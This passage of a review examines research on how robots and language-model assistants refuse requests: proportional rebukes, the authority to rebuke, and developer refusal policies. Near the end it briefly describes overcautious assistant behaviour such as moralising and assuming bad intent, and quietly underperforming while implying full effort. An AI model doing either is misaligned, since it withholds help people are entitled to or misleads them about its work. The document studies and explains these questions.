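Mott and colleagues concluded that robots should follow "bounded proportionality", which means that a refusal should match the severity of the wrong but use only direct language. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) then repeated the experiment online with 200 people, who each watched four videos. The table gives their average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

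| Reply | Harshness | Effectiveness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt: "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 3.83 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Formal: an apology and "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 2.25 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Friendly: "Well, aren't you trying to get us written up today?" | 3.18 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Vague: "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 3.13 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

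The two direct replies, blunt and formal, did better than the two indirect ones on effectiveness and appropriateness. This is good evidence for the "bounded" part of the proposal, though each strategy had only one script. Neither indirect reply says no, so people may have objected to the lack of an answer more than to the style. One participant complained that a teammate couldn't tell whether the robot meant yes or no.

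The evidence for proportionality is weaker. The student study found signs that the best reply depended on the request, with Bayes factors of 13.5 for effectiveness and 34.5 for appropriateness. In the larger study, the evidence was against such a dependence for effectiveness, by a factor of about 8, and inconclusive for appropriateness. Mott and colleagues still recommend the blunt reply for wrongs with material consequences and the formal reply for social ones. But the formal reply was the most appropriate overall and about as effective as the blunt one, so their data would equally support using it every time.

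People still judged the reply against the offence, and found the same reply more excessively polite when the request was to tamper with pay than when it was to play a prank. But the replies covered a narrow range, and participants placed even the blunt one slightly on the polite side of the scale. The experiment therefore couldn't show the effects of a robot being much too harsh, which were the clearest finding in 2019.

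Together with the Battleship studies, these results suggest that a robot can soften a refusal and still be clear by speaking formally and apologizing, and that hinting is a riskier way to soften it.

The severity of a request seems to have even less effect on which reasons people want to hear. In Hanson and colleagues' videos, the cup aimed at the sleeping person held hot coffee, water or nothing. Participants chose a refusal that included the moral reason in 84 of 97 cases for the empty cup, 84 for the water and 90 for the coffee. However, they considered even the request with the empty cup fairly wrong, and the moral reason was worded to match each request's severity, from "kind of wrong" to "really wrong". The experiment therefore doesn't show how sternly a robot should give that reason.

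### The authority to rebuke

A robot that refuses to open a wallet and says "You shouldn't ask me" is judging the person as well as declining to take part, and people may doubt that a machine has any right to do that. Mott, Fanganello and Williams acknowledge this doubt. They cite research in which people expected to have more power over a robot than over a human in the same role, and suggest that many would rather leave rebukes to the humans present. Briggs and colleagues add that if a robot with little standing rebukes someone publicly, it may fail to influence anyone and may lose what standing it has.

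In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, Zhu, Williams, Jackson and colleagues (2020) use Confucian ethics to defend the rebuke. In Confucian ethics, a person's duties come from their roles, and a good friend has a duty to object when you do wrong. Someone who only tries to please you is neglecting your moral development. Zhu and colleagues argue that a robot teammate has a similar role, so it should sometimes rebuke people even when this is impolite. Beyond protecting a norm, the rebuke is meant to make people reflect on what their request shows about them.

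The comparison with friendship is strained, since a friend has usually earned the right to criticise and can be criticised in return. Zhu and colleagues partly answer this by allowing that a robot may be incapable of moral growth and still be useful if it helps people to reflect. But this defence depends on whether rebukes have that effect, and the experiments on harshness measured only immediate opinions of the robot and the request. Elder (2023), in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, notes that the value of shame is also disputed. Confucian philosophy associates it with moral development, while much English-language philosophy and psychology presumes that it is largely destructive.

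Role ethics could also count against the rebuke. If a robot's role determines how it may speak, a robot tutor might be entitled to scold a pupil even though a delivery robot could not scold a customer. A robot can avoid much of this problem by talking about its own conduct. Briggs and colleagues contrast "I would be a bad robot if I did that!" with a reply that calls the requester a bad person. With the first reply, the robot still gives a moral reason but claims much less authority over the listener.

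Even the mildest refusal enforces norms that somebody chose. In the formula above, someone has to supply the value of S, the "actual" severity of the wrong. Participants in the 2025 replication noticed this problem when Mott and colleagues asked what else they would want to know before judging such a robot in real life. Seventeen mentioned its power to enforce its designers' norms, and about 15 mentioned its creators' values and possible biases. Sixteen asked whether the organisation had given it power over the workers, and about 20 worried about what it recorded or who would see the data.

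These are small shares of 200 people, and the robot in the story kept the score and handed out the pay codes, which would make it seem like a supervisor. But the question mentioned neither power nor privacy, so the participants brought up these concerns themselves. The counts don't measure how many others would have agreed if asked directly.

Williams has made a broader version of the criticism. According to Hanson and colleagues, Williams argues in a 2024 paper on roboticists' power that many robot designs reinforce oppressive power structures by default, and that robots' persuasiveness makes this worse. For example, a workplace robot that follows the employer's list of norms would refuse to subtract five minutes from a worker's recorded time, but might have no rule against a manager setting an impossible deadline. Wen and Williams similarly warn against "norm policing" and misuse by law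 enforcement.

The surveillance problem is more serious for some robots than for others. A robot that refuses a command needs to understand the command and its likely consequences. A robot that calls out bad behaviour in general has to watch people who aren't talking to it, and if it judges repeat offenders, it has to remember what they did. Mott and colleagues conclude from the replication that designers should sometimes leave out the rebuke, however well worded, because the monitoring it requires could do more harm than the rebuke does good.

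Wen and Williams suggest asking the communities that will live with a robot which norms it should follow. Refusals based on those norms would have a better claim to legitimacy than refusals based on a list written by the manufacturer. But asking would not settle what the robot should do when community members disagree, and Wen and Williams leave open when it should look for common ground and when it should accept their differences.

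## Whether the findings apply to refusals by language models

In 2019, Jackson and Williams wrote that it was unknown whether assistants without a robot's body, such as Apple's Siri, could weaken moral norms as their robot had. Language models differ from Pepper in their users as well as in lacking a body. Unlike Pepper's audience, a person typing a request wants something, can act on the answer, may use the assistant every day and may live anywhere in the world.

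### From watching a request to making one

People who imagined ordering a robot to destroy a computer reacted much like those who watched someone else give Pepper a similar order, so the effect may not depend on being a bystander. But neither group had any reason to want a computer damaged, and both generally began by thinking it wrong, which left much room for their ratings of how acceptable it was to rise. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fake receipt has probably already found an excuse for it, and a careless reply can't do much to weaken a norm that the person has set aside. Someone who is still hesitating, though, might be especially ready to take a helpful question as permission. The experiments don't show which kind of user is more common.

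Refusals probably affect the requester more than an onlooker, because they threaten the requester's face. The Battleship viewers only watched, so they may have underestimated how unpleasant it is to have a machine tell you "It's wrong!"

### From ratings to behaviour

All the clarification studies measured answers to questionnaires. Jackson and Williams acknowledge this and write that a robot's influence would be much more concerning if it changed what people do.

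The best evidence on behaviour comes from Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz's experiments on robot protest, which Briggs and colleagues summarise. Participants told a small Nao robot to knock over towers of coloured drinks cans. When they met the robot, it was finishing the red tower. It knocked over the other towers on command but protested when a participant chose the red one. If the participant insisted, it protested again and eventually showed signs of distress, but it obeyed after three repeated requests.

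When the robot protested, nearly everyone who still had other towers left chose a different one. Most of those who came back to the red tower repeated the order to knock it down, but between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot had used up its refusals. Briggs and Scheutz found this repeatedly, including with a non-humanoid robot and with a robot that had not built the tower itself.

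So a machine's refusal can change what people do, at least while they are dealing with the machine, but it is less clear that it changes their morals. Participants gave up almost nothing by moving on to another tower, and they may simply have felt sorry for the robot. The experiments also tested whether a protest restrains people, whereas the worry about clarification requests is that they encourage people. A closer test for chatbots would be whether someone refused a forged document by an assistant goes on to make one without its help.

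A machine might also influence conduct by giving moral advice. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, recruited 555 people online to read an illustrated story about a runaway train in a coal mine. A repairman can let the train crash and kill four miners, or switch it to a side rail where it will kill one. He asks his human or robot assistant for advice, and the assistant recommends switching or not switching.

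Participants blamed the robot more than the human for its advice (Bayes factor 122.4). The gap was clearest when the assistant advised against switching, with average blame of 5.3 out of 10 for the robot and 3.4 for the human. Participants also trusted the robot less on moral matters (3.7 versus 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 7), but thought it about as capable as the human overall. Starr and colleagues did not measure whether the advice changed participants' own views of the dilemma, so we can't tell from the study how persuasive either adviser was. But the gap in moral trust counts against the idea that a robot's example influences people as much as a human's.

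Starr and colleagues also left many people out of their reported results. Of the 370 who read about a robot adviser, they excluded the 38.9% who rejected the idea that a robot could deserve blame. Jackson and Williams's argument relies on people treating talking machines as moral agents, and this group explicitly declined to do so in one important respect.

### Lasting change and other populations

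In the 2019 experiment, participants gave their final ratings immediately after a ten-second video. Jackson and Williams ask how long such an effect would last and whether it would end when people left the room, but collected no data on either question.

Repeated use could increase the effect or reduce it. Someone who talks to an assistant every day might gradually absorb its apparent standards, or might learn that it often asks for details before it declines and stop taking its questions as a sign of approval. Researchers can't distinguish between these possibilities by showing people a single video.

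The 2019 participants were also a narrow group. All were workers in the United States on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Their average age was 36, about two thirds were men, and they typically rated their experience with robots and AI at 2 out of 7. Jackson and Williams had thought that experienced people might dismiss a robot's unfortunate implications as accidents. They found no sign of this, but only six participants rated their experience at 4 or higher, so the study could hardly have detected such an effect. This limitation matters more now that many people have used chatbots for years.

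Culture could matter too. Briggs and colleagues point out that societies differ in their norms and in how much weight they give each one, so the same refusal may seem proportionate in one country and rude in another. There is some evidence of similarity across cultures, as Starr and colleagues report that an earlier finding about how people blame humans and robots in a dilemma like the one in the mine also held in a Japanese sample. But that finding concerns people's judgements about machines, not whether a machine can change people's judgements.

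### From a robot's body to text

Implicature requires only words and a listener who assumes that the speaker is cooperating, so a question on a screen should suggest willingness as readily as a spoken one. The 2018 participants read on a screen and never saw a robot, yet their ratings rose. However, they were still imagining a robot that could destroy the computer, so the study did not test whether the effect occurs when people are not imagining a body.

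The can-tower experiments offer similar support. Briggs and colleagues report that the robot's protests discouraged people whether it spoke them or displayed them as text. But here too, the participants were dealing with a physical robot that could knock things over.

Starr and colleagues cite research suggesting that a body affects moral judgement in a less obvious way. People blamed humans, humanoid robots and AI systems with no body more for sacrificing one person than for doing nothing. Mechanical-looking robots were the only ones they blamed more for doing nothing. If people judge a disembodied AI more like a human than like a mechanical-looking robot, then less of a body doesn't always mean less moral standing. But these studies measured blame, and people may blame a system without taking moral guidance from it.

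In the article on their clarification algorithm, Jackson and Williams argued that the stakes are higher with robots because robots have physical abilities and because they are somewhere between a tool and a member of the group. The first reason separates robots from language models less clearly than it did in 2022. Language models can now take actions through other software, and in September 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated its guidance for models with rules about limiting irreversible actions, according to its *Model Release Notes*. When a language model that can delete files asks "which file should I delete?", the question suggests that it is about to act, just as Pepper's question did. The second reason still distinguishes robots to some extent, since a robot that shares an office with people may come to seem like a colleague in a way that a web page does not.

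Together, these findings make it plausible that a chatbot's question could affect how permissible an act seems, but they give no basis for predicting the size of the effect. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to different chatbot replies and then measured their moral judgements, a comparison that would answer Jackson and Williams's question about Siri.

### How developers want models to refuse

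Developers have moved away from treating refusal as a yes-or-no choice. In August 2025, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* introduced a training method that judges whether the model's answer is safe, not whether the user is good or bad. Its opening example is a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone preparing for a holiday, doing a school project or building explosives. A safe completion gives as much help as the safety rules allow, which may mean general guidance without the dangerous details. In training, OpenAI penalises answers that break the rules, with heavier penalties for worse breaches, and rewards the remaining answers for being helpful.

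In September 2025, OpenAI made this the refusal style in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) told models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that required a refusal or a safe completion.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following the relevant social and professional norms, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Under a new subsection, models should use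 the conversation, stored memories and other context to work out what someone intends.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also removed most of the detailed rules on style, so the tone of a refusal now depends more on the model's judgement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz still found the new text "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. He also complained, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A request is often difficult when the person's motive is unclear.

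*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct guidance on moralising. It describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. The faults it lists in an overcautious assistant include lecturing people who haven't asked for moral advice and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. It also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the reply that would work best across the whole group. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous.

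Claude may help with only part of a task, but it must not quietly do a worse job while implying that this is its best. Anthropic adds that Claude need not give its reasons for declining, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. It should still make clear that it isn't helping, like a "transparent conscientious objector".

These documents describe what developers want, but models don't always comply. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Those models are now old, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI had acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the October text.

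### A forged doctor's note

Suppose someone wants to give their manager a doctor's note saying they had flu, and asks an assistant to write it in the name of a real local doctor. The table shows four possible replies and what each would suggest to a listener who reasons as Grice described. These are predictions from his theory, not experimental results.

| Reply | What it suggests about the assistant | What it suggests about the user |
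|---|---|---|
| "For which date?" | It will write the note | The request is acceptable |
| "I can't help with that." | It won't write the note, for some unstated reason | Little |
| "You shouldn't ask me to forge a note. It's dishonest." | It objects on moral grounds | The user is dishonest |
| "I won't write a note in a doctor's name, but I can help you explain your absence or ask the clinic for a certificate." | It objects to the forgery but not to the user's wider aim | The user may have an honest reason |

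Asking about the date repeats Pepper's mistake, because the note would be forged whatever its date. Jackson and Williams's algorithm would refuse the request without asking for the date.

"Will the doctor review and sign this?" is a better question. The user might be a receptionist who drafts letters for the doctor's approval, in which case the request is harmless. Because the question is about the fact that matters, it suggests that the assistant would help if the doctor will review and sign the letter, but not otherwise. It doesn't protect against a user who lies, and asking it before every routine letter would be tiresome.

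The rebuke suits a user who really is cheating but insults the receptionist. The flat refusal is less insulting, but neither user learns what was wrong. Partial help works reasonably well for both. The assistant states the moral limit as a fact about its own conduct, which avoids much of the objection that a machine has no authority to judge people, and gives an honest user a next step.

Partial help can mislead too. If the assistant supplied a blank letter with a space for the doctor's signature and didn't mention forgery, the user could reasonably conclude that the assistant approved of the plan. The first half of the reply in the table prevents this. Anthropic's rule that Claude should be open about what it is withholding has the same effect, although Anthropic presents the rule as a matter of honesty.

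### Jackson's two lessons and the developers' rules

Jackson's research has two main lessons for designers. A machine should check every reading of a request before asking about it, and the harshness of its refusal should match the severity of the wrong. The developers' rules address the same problems, but this isn't evidence that the companies drew on the robotics papers, since anyone who builds a machine that declines requests has to decide what it may ask and how firmly it should speak.

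In principle, current language models can check whether a request is acceptable before asking for details. In 2021, Briggs and colleagues argued against using neural dialogue systems that learn to produce replies directly from examples, because such systems could not consider what their wording implied. Today's models can reason at length before they answer, so a model can notice that a forged note would be unacceptable whatever its date. But it may not consider the point, whereas DIARC always runs the check as part of its program.

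The lesson is harder to apply when the uncertainty is about someone's purpose. Jackson and Williams's robot can safely assume good intentions, because fetching the plastic vase is harmless whoever asks. With the firework question, the innocent and dangerous readings require the same information, so assuming good intentions doesn't make the answer safe. OpenAI's method deals with this by checking the content of the reply. An assistant could use both checks, first ruling out the forbidden readings and then asking whether its answer would be safe even if it had misjudged the user.

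The approaches conflict over whether to match harshness to severity. OpenAI also takes severity into account in training, but uses it to control what information the model gives away. A model trained this way could completely refuse a very dangerous request and still be polite. For example, under the rules for teenagers that OpenAI added in December 2025, models should refuse to take part in dangerous activities while treating teenagers respectfully and offering safer alternatives.

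The conflict is smaller when the user's intent is uncertain, since Briggs and colleagues also favour a softer refusal or a question then. Intent is usually uncertain for a language model, which often has only a few lines of text to go on and can't see who wrote them. A robot that sees a student reaching for someone else's wallet has much better grounds for a rebuke. The robotics research therefore gives chatbot developers little reason to add rebukes to ordinary refusals.

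A disagreement remains when the user states a harmful purpose. If the person asking for the note adds that it will get a colleague sacked, proportionality favours open disapproval, and under the Confucian argument for rebukes, silence would fail to help the person improve. Anthropic, however, would allow Claude to decline without explanation. In Hanson and colleagues' experiment, people strongly preferred a refusal that gave the moral reason to one that gave no reason. That supports explaining the refusal, but doesn't show that the explanation has to be harsh. "I won't help with this because it could cost someone their job" gives the reason without describing the user's character.

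### Satisfaction and moral judgement

Developers mostly judge refusals by different standards from Jackson's. OpenAI reports that safe completions improved safety and helpfulness compared with refusal-based training. Neither result shows whether users came away thinking the harmful act was more acceptable.

User feedback also influences tone. In March 2026, OpenAI changed one of its ChatGPT models to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", citing user feedback. People who dislike being refused will tend to reward softer replies. This may do no harm, since the wording of Pepper's refusals in the Battleship study affected how likeable it seemed but not how permissible people thought compliance would be. Measuring only satisfaction would not have revealed the second result.

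A direct test could use the request for a forged doctor's note. Participants would ask a text assistant for the note, rate how acceptable this forgery and a different one are, and then receive at random either one of the four replies or no reply. They would repeat the ratings immediately afterwards and a few weeks later.

Such a study would need many more people than the robot experiments had. For a standard comparison of two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of people in each group is roughly:

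n = 16 / d²

In 2019, Jackson and Williams estimated an effect of about one standard deviation between groups. Detecting an effect that large takes only 16 people per group. If a chatbot's reply had a fifth of that effect, a study would need about 400 people per group, or 2,000 for all five groups. A study with 29 people per group would probably miss it, even though an effect of that size could matter in a system that millions of people use.
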